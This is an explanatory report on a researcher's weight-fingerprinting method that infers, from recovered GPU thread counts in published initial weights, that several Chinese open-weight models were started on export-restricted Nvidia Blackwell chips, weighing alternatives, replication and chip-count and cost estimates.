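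A perfect score on 24 models doesn't by itself guarantee a very low error rate, since a method that got 12 percent of models wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes. But the sigma figures already show that random errors are unlikely, so the comparison is more useful as a check for systematic errors, such as a bug that shifts every count.

The mix of chips also matters, because a method that labeled every model Hopper would score perfectly on a list of Hopper models. Most of the support for the Blackwell readings therefore comes from models whose developers say they used Blackwell.

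Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is the most useful of these. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and DePue's method gives 152 SMs, the correct number for that chip. The main rival explanation, that the model was trained on AMD hardware, is very unlikely for a model made by Nvidia. A small uncertainty remains because the phase that used the GB200 may not be the one that began from random weights. A correct reading of 152 also doesn't directly test whether the method is right when it gives 148.

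The recovered count is very unlikely to be slightly off, such as 148 when the true number is 144, because the match almost disappears if the count is wrong by even one SM. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reprints a chart from DePue's report in which the correlation peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

### Tests on physical Blackwell chips

A search through trillions of combinations depends on calculating what each chip would have produced, so a mistake in that calculation could affect every result. Running ordinary PyTorch on a real chip is a good way to check the calculation. DePue did this for V4-Flash and Kimi K3, but not for the other four models.

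For V4-Flash he took 469 rows of weights that appeared to have kept their starting values. Antipov reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of the rows with a correlation above 0.99, that 445 of those matched exactly, bit for bit, and that an H100 couldn't reproduce them.

The exact matches are much stronger evidence than a high correlation would be. They also mean that training did not change those rows at all, even through weight decay. Many training recipes exempt some blocks of weights from decay, and DeepSeek's may have exempted these rows.

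For Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200 and used the recovered seed to reproduce all 13 surviving rows. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed and thread count, so this test probably covers it as well. The evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash rests on the calculated layout alone.

These tests support the first two premises well. They show that a B300 could have produced V4-Flash's starting weights and that an H100 could not, but they can't rule out every other chip.

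### Other chips and settings

Some simple arithmetic eliminates most of the alternatives. The two thread counts factor as

303,104 = 2¹³ × 37

311,296 = 2¹⁴ × 19

PyTorch gives every unit on a chip the same number of threads, normally 2,048 or 1,536. Neither number is a multiple of 37 or 19, so the number of units must be a multiple of 37 to produce the first count and of 19 to produce the second. The H100 SXM, H200 and H800 have 132 units, which is not a multiple of 37 or 19. Those chips could not have produced either count, even if a lab had changed the number of threads per unit.

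Even a flawless Hopper chip couldn't produce the recovered pattern, because it would have 144 SMs, four fewer than a B200. Nvidia's software can split a GPU into smaller devices or restrict a program to part of it, but that only lowers the number of SMs. A GB200 could be made to look like a B200 this way, but that wouldn't matter much because both are Blackwell.

The PCIe H100 has 114 SMs, which is a multiple of 19, but each SM would need 2,730⅔ threads to match the GB200's thread count.

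Several other chips that a Chinese lab might plausibly have used also give the wrong count:

| Chip | Units × threads per unit | Thread count |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, a Hopper chip made for China | 78 × 2,048 | 159,744 |
| Nvidia A100 | 108 × 2,048 | 221,184 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card | 170 × 1,536 | 261,120 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card | 188 × 1,536 | 288,768 |
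| AMD MI308X, made for China | 80 × 2,048 | 163,840 |
| AMD MI300X, whole chip | 304 × 2,048 | 622,592 |

The H20 and MI308X are the most important rows, because Nvidia and AMD designed those chips to comply with US limits on sales to China. If either had shared a fingerprint with Blackwell, the readings would have had a fairly innocent explanation, but neither did. Blackwell gaming cards couldn't account for the result either.

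Chinese-designed GPUs are harder to exclude. Some of their makers write software that runs PyTorch's Nvidia code with few changes, so the same thread rule might apply. A domestic chip with 152 units and room for 2,048 threads on each would then look like a GB200, and it would need no US licence. DePue hasn't identified such a chip. He says AMD hardware is the only alternative he has "identified", which leaves open that others exist.

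The six readings fall on exactly two numbers, the same two that Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips would give. A rival explanation also has to account for both. A single unknown chip with 152 units would explain four of the models but not V4-Flash or MiniMax-M3.

Software can also deliberately copy the layout of a chip it isn't running on. A lab might do this to restart a run from the same weights on a different machine. But someone would still have had to choose a Blackwell thread count, most likely because the original run used Blackwell. A lab that wanted to hide its hardware would have imitated Hopper instead.

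### The AMD alternative

AMD's MI300X, a large data-center chip that competes with Nvidia's, is the only alternative to Blackwell that DePue has shown can produce the pattern. PyTorch uses the same code to fill a block of weights on both makers' chips. According to Owen, DePue configured an MI300X to use 148 or 152 of its compute units (AMD's term for its processing units) and confirmed that it reproduced the two Blackwell layouts.

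DePue considers AMD very unlikely for the five models he couldn't settle, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is stronger for 148 than for 152.

AMD's MI300X has 304 compute units, with 38 on each of its eight compute dies (separate pieces of silicon). AMD's software can make one chip appear to programs as several smaller devices, and one of its partition modes splits the chip in two. Each half would have four dies and 152 units, so PyTorch would give it 311,296 threads, the same number as on a GB200. Nobody would have to switch off individual units. If a data center had left its MI300X chips in the two-way mode, a lab could have produced the GB200 fingerprint without meaning to do anything unusual.

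An AMD explanation is much less plausible for MiniMax-M3, with its reading of 148, than for the models with a reading of 152. The number 148 isn't an even share of 304, and a half-chip device would have to lose four of its 152 units, perhaps one from each die, to reach it. The remaining doubt is mostly about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash.

The whole MI300X would also match the GB200's count if PyTorch used 1,024 threads per compute unit instead of 2,048, since 304 × 1,024 is again 311,296. This would be a serious problem if it happened under ordinary settings. DePue describes the AMD hardware as "specially configured", which suggests an MI300X doesn't match by default. Still, anyone repeating his work should test several versions of AMD's software to confirm this.

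Even the two-way split would be an odd choice for training a frontier model, because each half has only half the chip's memory and the lab has to coordinate twice as many devices. Developers of very large models usually want fewer devices with more memory each. Splitting a chip makes more sense for a provider that rents capacity to many small customers.

DePue's point about configuring a whole cluster is weaker if a lab created the starting weights separately from training, because the lab would have needed only one AMD machine. But that would have required two unusual choices, and there is no evidence that any of the four companies made either.

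The pattern's appearance in models from three companies doesn't rule out an odd AMD setting, because the companies might have rented from the same provider, where one technician's decision could explain several models. The companies' histories give better reasons to doubt the AMD explanation. DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in the same month, and V4-Flash has passed a direct test for Nvidia hardware. It would be strange for the company to have used a Blackwell chip to start one and half of an AMD chip to start the other.

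The physical test on Kimi K3 doesn't show whether only Blackwell could have produced the pattern. A GB200 reproduced the surviving rows, but an MI300X with 152 active units would put the same numbers in the same places. Telling the two apart requires looking at the numbers' final digits.

If AMD chips produced the pattern in some of the models, the identification of Blackwell would be wrong for those models, but the companies would still have used export-restricted hardware.

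### The arithmetic test for DeepSeek-V4-Flash

Nvidia and AMD chips produce the same whole numbers from Philox, because multiplying whole numbers leaves no room for rounding. Small differences can arise when the software turns those numbers into draws from a bell curve. A standard way to do this, the Box-Muller method, takes two random numbers between 0 and 1, u₁ and u₂, and calculates

z = √(−2 ln u₁) × cos(2π u₂)

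A computer can only approximate logarithms and cosines. Each chipmaker has its own code for doing so, and the results sometimes differ in the last digit. Most of these differences disappear when the software rounds a weight to fewer digits for storage. But occasionally two chipmakers' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the stored weights differ.

Owen says only that DePue's test compares small differences in how Nvidia and AMD hardware perform a single calculation. Those differences likely come from a step like this one. DePue found 377 surviving values in V4-Flash for which the two makers' hardware would produce different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

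The other 14 values, 3.7 percent of the 377, matched neither. About 5 percent of the 469 rows also failed to match the B300 bit for bit, so training may have slightly altered a few values. If an AMD chip had created the weights, most of the 377 values should have matched AMD. None did, and 363 matched Nvidia, so there is no reasonable case that an AMD chip created the weights.

This test identifies the chip's maker but not its generation. An H100 might well give the same final digits as a B300, so the evidence for Blackwell still depends on the thread count. The final digits point to Nvidia, and among Nvidia's chips the thread count of 303,104 points to a B200 or B300. A Chinese chip would have had to match both Nvidia's thread count and its rounding to produce the same weights.

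The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, probably because it needs weights that are unchanged to the last digit. Weight decay shrinks a row but preserves its pattern, which is enough to recover the thread count. However, the software rounds the smaller numbers again, which erases the tiny difference between Nvidia's and AMD's results. Kimi K3 also has only 13 surviving rows, compared with 469 in V4-Flash.

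A measurement supports the Blackwell reading for V4-Flash. For the five unsettled models, that reading depends on a judgment about what labs are likely to do, but the lack of a verdict isn't evidence for AMD.

### Replication and criticism

DePue published code with the report. Jones describes a public repository with scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, which readers can use to repeat the comparisons. One of the five is DeepSeek-V3, an older model from the Hopper era, so the repository covers at most four of the six Blackwell readings.

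Jones points out that releasing code is not the same as independent replication. Running DePue's scripts on the rows he selected can confirm his arithmetic, but it would also repeat any mistake in the scripts or in the choice of rows. A better replication would use separately written code on rows taken directly from the developer's published files. Jones adds that it should specify the software, hardware and settings.

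Antipov wrote on 16 November that there was no independent confirmation of all the findings. No such confirmation appears to have been published by early December, nor does any detailed technical criticism. The objections in press coverage, including the AMD alternative, are mostly limits that DePue described himself.

DePue reproduced the 445 rows bit for bit on a B300. Darth Sahara (2026), in *В 6 китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, mistakenly credits DeepSeek with the reproduction, which could give the impression that DeepSeek has confirmed the result.

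Other researchers' silence is only weak evidence that the finding is right, because perhaps nobody has tried to check it. A serious error in the V4-Flash result would be easy to expose, since the test on a real chip needs one B300 for a short time. The models with a reading of 152 need more work, beginning with a test of whether an MI300X in its two-way mode reproduces the surviving rows of Kimi K3.

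## What was found in each lab's models

DePue's summary table covers eleven models from the four labs. Each lab's older models match Hopper and its newest ones match Blackwell, but the labs switched at different times. The last column below gives the chip the developer itself named, where Unemployment Labs records one.

| Lab | Model | Released | SMs | Matching chips | Chip named by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
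| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 132 | Hopper | H800 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 132 | Hopper | H800 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 132 | Hopper | H800 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | Nov 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | – |
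| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | Apr 2026 | 132 | Hopper | – |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | Jun 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | – |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | Aug 2026 | 132 | Hopper | – |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | Oct 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | – |

The labs named the H800 for three models that match Hopper, but the table lists no named chip for any model that matches Blackwell. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the table also lists no named chip for MiniMax-M2.7 or Ling-3.0-flash, which both match Hopper. Hugging Face's audit also found that most developers don't name their chips.

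Each model's release date is only the latest time its lab could have created the starting weights. Training a large model takes months, so if the April readings are right, DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips well before April.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek was fairly open about the hardware behind V3, reporting in its paper on the model that the full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, quotes this figure in one of its examples.

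DeepSeek disclosed much less about the hardware for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the training settings for V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, and V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, including their learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of training text. But its description of the training setup gives neither the type of chip nor the number of GPU-hours.

DeepSeek mentions hardware in a passage about moving data between chips while they calculate. It tested its method on Nvidia GPUs, without specifying their generation, and on Ascend chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The speedups it reports are for running models, including generating answers for reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

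The two V4 models have different thread counts even though DeepSeek trained them with largely the same setup. This makes an error in DeepSeek's software a less likely explanation, because it would probably have affected both models in the same way. If both readings are right, DeepSeek used at least two kinds of Blackwell system, possibly in different data centers or from different suppliers.

The training settings also raise a puzzle about V4-Flash. DeepSeek gives a weight decay of 0.1 for the embedding table and most other weights, and its description mentions no exceptions. With 32 trillion tokens, mostly in batches of 75.5 million, the run took about 420,000 steps, and the learning rate was 0.00027 for most of them. By the formula for D in the earlier section on training, a row that received no corrections would have shrunk to

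exp(−0.1 × 0.00027 × 420,000) ≈ 0.00001

or about one hundred-thousandth of its starting size. Yet a B300 reproduced 445 of V4-Flash's surviving rows bit for bit.

Those rows must have escaped the decay. DeepSeek's software may, for example, skip rows that receive no corrections. Developers often leave such details out of technical reports. Anyone repeating the test should check which part of the model the rows come from and why they didn't shrink.

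Decay this strong probably left too little of the starting values to detect in the rest of V4-Flash, so the evidence for this model depends heavily on the unchanged rows. V4-Pro had a lower learning rate and fewer steps, so by the same calculation its ordinary weights kept about 0.0009 of their starting values, roughly 80 times as much as in V4-Flash. That is still tiny, but V4-Pro also has far more weights over which a faint match can add up.

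### Moonshot AI

Moonshot's change came between K2.5 and K3. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a paper on identifying who or what wrote a text, lists the release dates as 27 January 2026 for K2.5, 20 April for K2.6 and 16 July for K3. DePue's summary table does not include K2.6.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI didn't name the training chips in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), and left further training details to a technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) reports that the company later published that report along with the weights.

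The launch post does name an Nvidia chip, the H200, in describing a test of how well K3 writes fast code for GPUs. Moonshot had K3 work on that chip and on a GPU from an unnamed "alternative vendor". An August copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* refers to "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs" instead of the H200.

The tests show only which chips Moonshot had available for checking K3's code, and a company can easily own H200s while training on something else. Some early coverage read too much into these details. The summary of James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, describes Moonshot's disclosures as pointing to export-grade Nvidia chips and another vendor's GPUs, which would conflict with DePue's reading if it meant the training hardware.

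Number formats are also a poor guide to which chips trained a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot both adapted their models to MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits plus a scale shared by a small group of weights. Blackwell has circuits for calculating in this format and Hopper doesn't, but either company could have chosen it while using Hopper chips. DeepSeek converted the 4-bit weights to an 8-bit format during training so that it could keep using its existing software, and Moonshot says it chose the format for broad hardware compatibility.

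#### Kimi K3.1-Pro and the number of runs

K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3. DePue suggests it may be a copy of K3 with more post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training starts from existing weights instead of initializing new ones, so K3.1-Pro would have kept K3's fingerprint.

In that case, the six Blackwell models come from five training runs, and K3.1-Pro adds almost no evidence beyond K3. DePue's estimates of how many chips the labs needed also cover five runs.

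A shared seed doesn't prove that the two models came from one run. Many developers leave the same seed in their settings file for years, so two models of the same design would start with identical weights even if the lab trained them separately. Comparing the published weights should settle the question, because post-training usually changes them only a little, while a second full run would produce very different weights. The version number and the gap of only four months both favour DePue's suggestion.

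#### Kimi K2.7-Code

Moonshot posted K2.7-Code six weeks before K3, which puts it in June 2026. The model is built on Hopper-era weights but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300. DePue doesn't count it among the six.

A mixture like this can arise when a developer adds a new component to an existing model, such as the module some models use to predict several tokens ahead. The new component's random starting values have the fingerprint of the chip that generated them, while the older weights keep their original one. Even a small part of a model this large can contain many millions of weights, enough to detect a thread count.

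K2.7-Code suggests that Moonshot was using Blackwell chips for at least some of its work before it released K3. It also makes AMD hardware a slightly less likely explanation for K3, because K2.7-Code's count of 148 is much harder to get from AMD hardware than K3's 152. If Moonshot already had Blackwell chips by June, they are the more plausible explanation for K3 too. K3 would have involved a different Blackwell product, so Moonshot would have used at least two kinds, as DeepSeek apparently did.

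The older part of K2.7-Code also shows why the date of a lab's last Hopper model is a poor guide to when the lab stopped using Hopper. Moonshot published K2.7-Code, with mainly Hopper-era weights, in June 2026, but had created the starting values of those weights much earlier. K2.5 could have inherited its fingerprint from K2 in the same way, so the change between K2.5 and K3 gives only a rough idea of when Moonshot got access to Blackwell.

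### MiniMax and Ant Group

MiniMax released M2.7, which matches Hopper, in April 2026 and M3, which matches the B200 or B300, in June. Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash, which matches Hopper, in August and Ling-3.1-flash, which matches the GB200 or GB300, in October. Neither company necessarily changed its hardware within two months, because a lab can start training one model before it finishes another.

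The readings suggest that Ling-3.1-flash is more than the small update to Ling-3.0-flash that its name might imply. Further training can wear away a model's starting values, but it can't rearrange them from a Hopper layout into a Blackwell one, so Ant must have started again from new random weights, at least in the parts DePue tested. Tests on several separate parts of the model would show whether all of it has the newer fingerprint or, as with K2.7-Code, only an added part does.

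The readings for these two companies have less corroborating evidence, because Unemployment Labs mentions no earlier allegations against them and DePue didn't test their weights on a physical Blackwell chip.

### Models that did not match Blackwell

DePue also examined models from other Chinese developers. The newest models from Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun that he could read all match Hopper. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on specialized AI chips, has no Nvidia fingerprint.

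These results make it less likely that a recent change in PyTorch made Hopper chips look like Blackwell, since such a change would probably affect new models from many labs. DePue found both Hopper and Blackwell readings in models from the same months. M2.7 came out in the same month as DeepSeek's V4 models, and Ling-3.0-flash came out after K3. The comparison doesn't rule out a coding change at just a few labs, but that change would have to produce the exact thread counts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

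The Hopper readings aren't evidence that those five labs followed the export rules, because the restricted H100 SXM has the same fingerprint as the H800. A recent model may also have inherited weights trained on Hopper from an older one. A lab that used Blackwell only to run finished models for customers would leave no trace of it in the weights.

One model's reading reveals little about which chips a company uses across all its models. Zhipu's newest readable GLM model matches Hopper, but Zhipu is also the only notable lab for which Hugging Face could record the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) includes an advertisement in which Zhipu describes its image generator, GLM-Image, as "trained entirely on domestic chips".

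Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, thinks Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. LongCat-2.0 would be an exception if Meituan's account of its training is right.

DePue's phrase "newest models we could read" also excludes an unknown number of models. The method can't examine models with private weights, and it can fail on published ones, for example if the developer initialized them on a CPU. Any of these labs could therefore have a newer model that began on Blackwell.

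DePue's main findings do not include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but the same report cites a Wall Street Journal story about roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips that were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Four labs' published weights gave Blackwell readings, but these can't establish how many other Chinese developers use the chips.

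## Whether the models were trained on Blackwell, and on how many chips

Even if the thread count does indicate a Blackwell chip, it identifies only the chip that generated the model's random starting weights. The fingerprint would be the same if the lab had then copied those weights to other chips for training.

Unemployment Labs labels a column in its main table "Chip the model was started on", which is what the method measures, but it describes some of its findings in terms of training. DePue's report limits its claims to initialization only in its more careful passages, although Owen says the report does so without making that distinction.

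Most headlines, including the one in Tom's Hardware, left out the distinction. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) also omits it from the title but quotes DePue's caveat in the article. Barmann writes that the companies began training on Nvidia's GPUs only in the last six months, but their older models match Nvidia chips too, and the dates in question are release dates. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, says the labs trained on Blackwell but did not necessarily use Nvidia chips for all of the training.

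### Why labs usually train where they start

When a lab starts a training run, its software normally creates the model on the GPUs that will train it. Each GPU sets the initial values of its share of the weights, and then training begins on the first batch of text.

To train on a different cluster from the one that generated the random weights, the lab would have to save the weights, copy them to the new cluster and load them there. For Kimi K3, at two bytes per weight, that is 5.6 terabytes. A data center can easily move that much data, but there is little reason to when the new cluster could generate its own random weights in moments. If the lab restarted the program on Hopper chips with the same seed, the new weights would have the Hopper arrangement, so a model trained on Hopper would have a Blackwell fingerprint only if someone had kept and reused the weights generated on Blackwell.

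DePue's comparison with 24 models whose developers had stated their training hardware also supports the inference. The fingerprint shows the hardware used for initialization, so if labs often initialized and trained models on different types of chip, some readings should have contradicted the developers' statements. None did, but 24 agreements are still consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

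That limit assumes the 24 models are representative, which is doubtful because the few developers that name their chips may have simpler arrangements than the rest. A lab that pieced together restricted chips from several suppliers has more to explain than a lab with one large cluster, and more reason to say nothing. It is also more likely to have moved a training run between clusters.

The 24 models probably aren't independent either, since a developer that released several would usually have started them the same way. If they reflect only 10 separate decisions about hardware, the limit rises to 26 percent. Some of the agreements are also loose. For example, a model started on H800s and trained on H100 SXMs would count as a match.

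Still, the habit comes mainly from how training software works, and Chinese labs use much the same software as everyone else. A 12 percent mismatch rate therefore seems more likely to be too high than too low.

Even at that rate, the evidence that at least one of the models was trained on Blackwell is much stronger than the evidence for any particular model. Suppose all the Blackwell readings are correct and the six models come from five separate runs. There would be about a 53 percent chance that the labs trained all five on the type of chip they started on, and about a 1 in 40,000 chance that they trained none of them that way. The second figure would be much higher if the runs had something in common, such as a provider that prepared everyone's models on one cluster and trained them on another, but there is no sign of such an arrangement.

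### Moves, mixtures and later stages

A lab can also change hardware partway through training. Developers regularly save the weights so they can resume after a crash, and they can resume on different chips. A run might begin on a small Blackwell cluster and continue on a larger Hopper one. The reverse is equally possible, and would leave a Hopper fingerprint on a model trained mostly on Blackwell. DePue's list could therefore miss some models and wrongly include others.

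Mixed clusters are less attractive because the GPUs in a large run usually work in step, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. A lab short of chips might accept the waste. If its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs had initialized different layers, those layers would have different thread counts, and an investigator could discover the mixture by testing each layer separately.

But that test can fail. Large training runs often use several complete copies of the model, each trained on different text, and the GPUs combine the copies' corrections after every batch. The software may create the starting weights for one copy and send them to the rest. If that copy were on Blackwell chips, the whole model would show the Blackwell fingerprint, even if all the other copies were on Hopper chips.

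A Blackwell fingerprint is evidence that a whole model was trained on Blackwell only if it appears in blocks throughout the model, because developers can add new parts to old weights. The small Blackwell part in Moonshot's K2.7-Code, for instance, is no evidence about which chips were used to train the rest of the model.

The fingerprint also provides no information about post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. DeepSeek could have done all of this on any hardware without leaving a trace. The evidence therefore covers, at most, pre-training, the long first stage of training.

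If the labs didn't pre-train on Blackwell, they most likely used Hopper, because Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs rarely pre-train on domestic chips. In February 2026, a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The GB300 is one of the two Nvidia chips that match K3's thread count, and Kratsios named it almost four months before DePue published. The officials gave no technical evidence, but their claims make it less likely that these labs used Blackwell only for initialization.

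### How DePue estimated the number of chips

DePue's estimates take for granted that each lab trained its model on the hardware that initialized it, so they aren't evidence that it did. They begin with the amount of arithmetic in a run:

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

The active weights are the weights a model uses to process a given token. All the models in question divide many of their weights into groups called experts and send each token to only a few experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token.

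The 6 is a standard approximation. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more.

The number of chips then depends on their speed and the length of the run:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × 0.35 × seconds of training)

GPUs never sustain their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. DePue assumes they average 35 percent of it. He also assumes a training run lasts two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

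V4-Pro makes a good example because DeepSeek published both of the model's inputs. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A GB200's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, and 35 percent of that is 8.75 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, one GPU would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 3.1 million hours. Finishing the work in 60 days would require about 2,140 GPUs, and finishing in 90 days about 1,430. DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, which fits a run of roughly 51 to 64 days.

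The formula matches DePue's estimate less closely for V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. With a B200's 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it gives about 870 GPUs over six weeks or 650 over eight, while DePue estimated 1,000 to 1,500. He may have assumed a lower speed or included work that the factor of 6 leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in a long text. Both results are still well within his outer range of 250 to 4,500.

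The same V4-Pro run would have taken about 3,600 H800s for three months. The model's size is therefore no proof that DeepSeek needed Blackwell.

#### The check against DeepSeek-V3

DePue tested the arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips. DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048.

V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 35 percent of that peak the run would need 2.6 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million for the full training, only about 6 percent more than this estimate.

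It is a weaker test of the chip count, because the count also depends on how long the run lasted. Dividing 2.6 million GPU-hours among 2,000 to 2,500 chips gives 44 to 55 days, and DeepSeek's own figures imply about 57. Assuming that V3's run lasted two to three months, as DePue does for most of the Blackwell models, would have given only 1,200 to 1,800 chips. Outsiders don't know how long the newer models' runs lasted.

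The check also doesn't show that 35 percent is right for Blackwell. Labs may get less out of a new chip until they adapt their software to it. But V3 used an 8-bit format for much of its arithmetic, which runs faster than 16-bit. Blackwell also supports 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still and could reduce the number of chips needed.

### The estimates for the five runs

DePue gives a best estimate and a much wider range for each run. The last column multiplies the best estimate by $70,000, the price per GPU that he uses.

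| Model | Blackwell GPUs, best estimate | Range | Cost of best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70–105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140–175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140–210 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35–42 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77–116 million |
| Sum | 6,600–9,250 | 2,600–27,000 | $462–648 million |

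Kimi K3.1-Pro has no row because it may come from the same run as K3.

The ranges matter more than the best estimates because they are so wide. Owen reports that DePue says he is not confident in these numbers. The upper end of the range is 8 times the lower end for K3 and V4-Pro, and 18 times for V4-Flash. The total is unlikely to be near 2,600 or 27,000, since all five estimates would have to be far off in the same direction. But a wrong assumption about how efficiently labs use Blackwell would push all five the same way.

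Token counts are another weak point. Emergent reports that DeepSeek disclosed its counts and that DePue estimated the others from the weights. The shrinkage of uncorrected rows can give some information about the length of a run, but calculating a token count from it also requires the learning rate, the strength of the decay and the batch size.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 104 billion active weights. By the simple formula, 2,000 GB200s could train a model of that size on about 22 trillion tokens in three months, and 3,000 could do it in two. The range in the best estimate for K3 therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the length of the run but not about the amount of text. If Moonshot trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, it would have needed about 3,000 chips for three months or 4,500 for two.

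#### The figure of 12,000

People sometimes cite a total of roughly 12,000 chips for the finding, but the figure's origin can't be traced. It doesn't match the sum of DePue's best estimates, although it is within the outer range.

Someone may have counted K3.1-Pro as a sixth run of the same size as K3, which would raise the upper best estimate to 12,250. They may instead have confused the figure with a sum of money, because the headline on the article page of Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) refers to a "$12 Billion Supply Network". Neither explanation has direct support, so the figure shouldn't be used.

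### Chips used and chips owned

Adding up the chips used in each run can count the same chips more than once, because two runs can use them at different times and a provider can rent one cluster to several customers in turn. V4-Pro, K3 and Ling-3.1-flash, released in April, July and October, all match the GB200 or GB300, so in principle one cluster of 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs could have trained all three. Another cluster of 1,000 to 1,500 could have trained V4-Flash and then MiniMax-M3, which both match the B200 or B300. On DePue's best estimates, the five runs could therefore have needed as few as 3,000 to 4,500 different chips. Nothing suggests that the labs shared clusters this way, but the weights don't rule it out.

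The labs could also have access to many more chips than the sum, because the formula leaves out the chips needed for experiments, failed runs, post-training and serving the finished model to users.

Estimates of the wider trade are far larger than the estimates for these five runs, so the labs could have used more chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equaled 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The best estimates for the five runs total roughly 15,000 to 23,000 H100 equivalents. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server and cooling, 9,250 Blackwell chips would need less than 0.02 gigawatts. These comparisons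 show only scale. Epoch AI's figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies used in other countries, and the labs may have trained some or all of these models abroad.

Individual deals can be much smaller than a training run. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a contract for 32 B300 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. These servers normally hold eight GPUs each, so the contract would cover 256 GPUs, about a tenth of the number DePue estimates for K3. The B300 fingerprint also doesn't match K3, though it would match the small newer part of K2.7-Code if Moonshot had the servers when it made that part.

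### What the cost figures rest on

DePue estimates that the largest cluster cost $150 million to $200 million and that all five together cost more than half a billion dollars. Emergent mistakenly gives the first figure as a cost per lab. MiniMax's cluster would have cost only about $40 million on the same assumptions.

The price of $70,000 per GPU comes from a single project. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, which works out to about $69,400 per chip. That probably includes servers and networking. It is a reasonable price for a large, openly purchased installation, but smugglers might charge considerably more.

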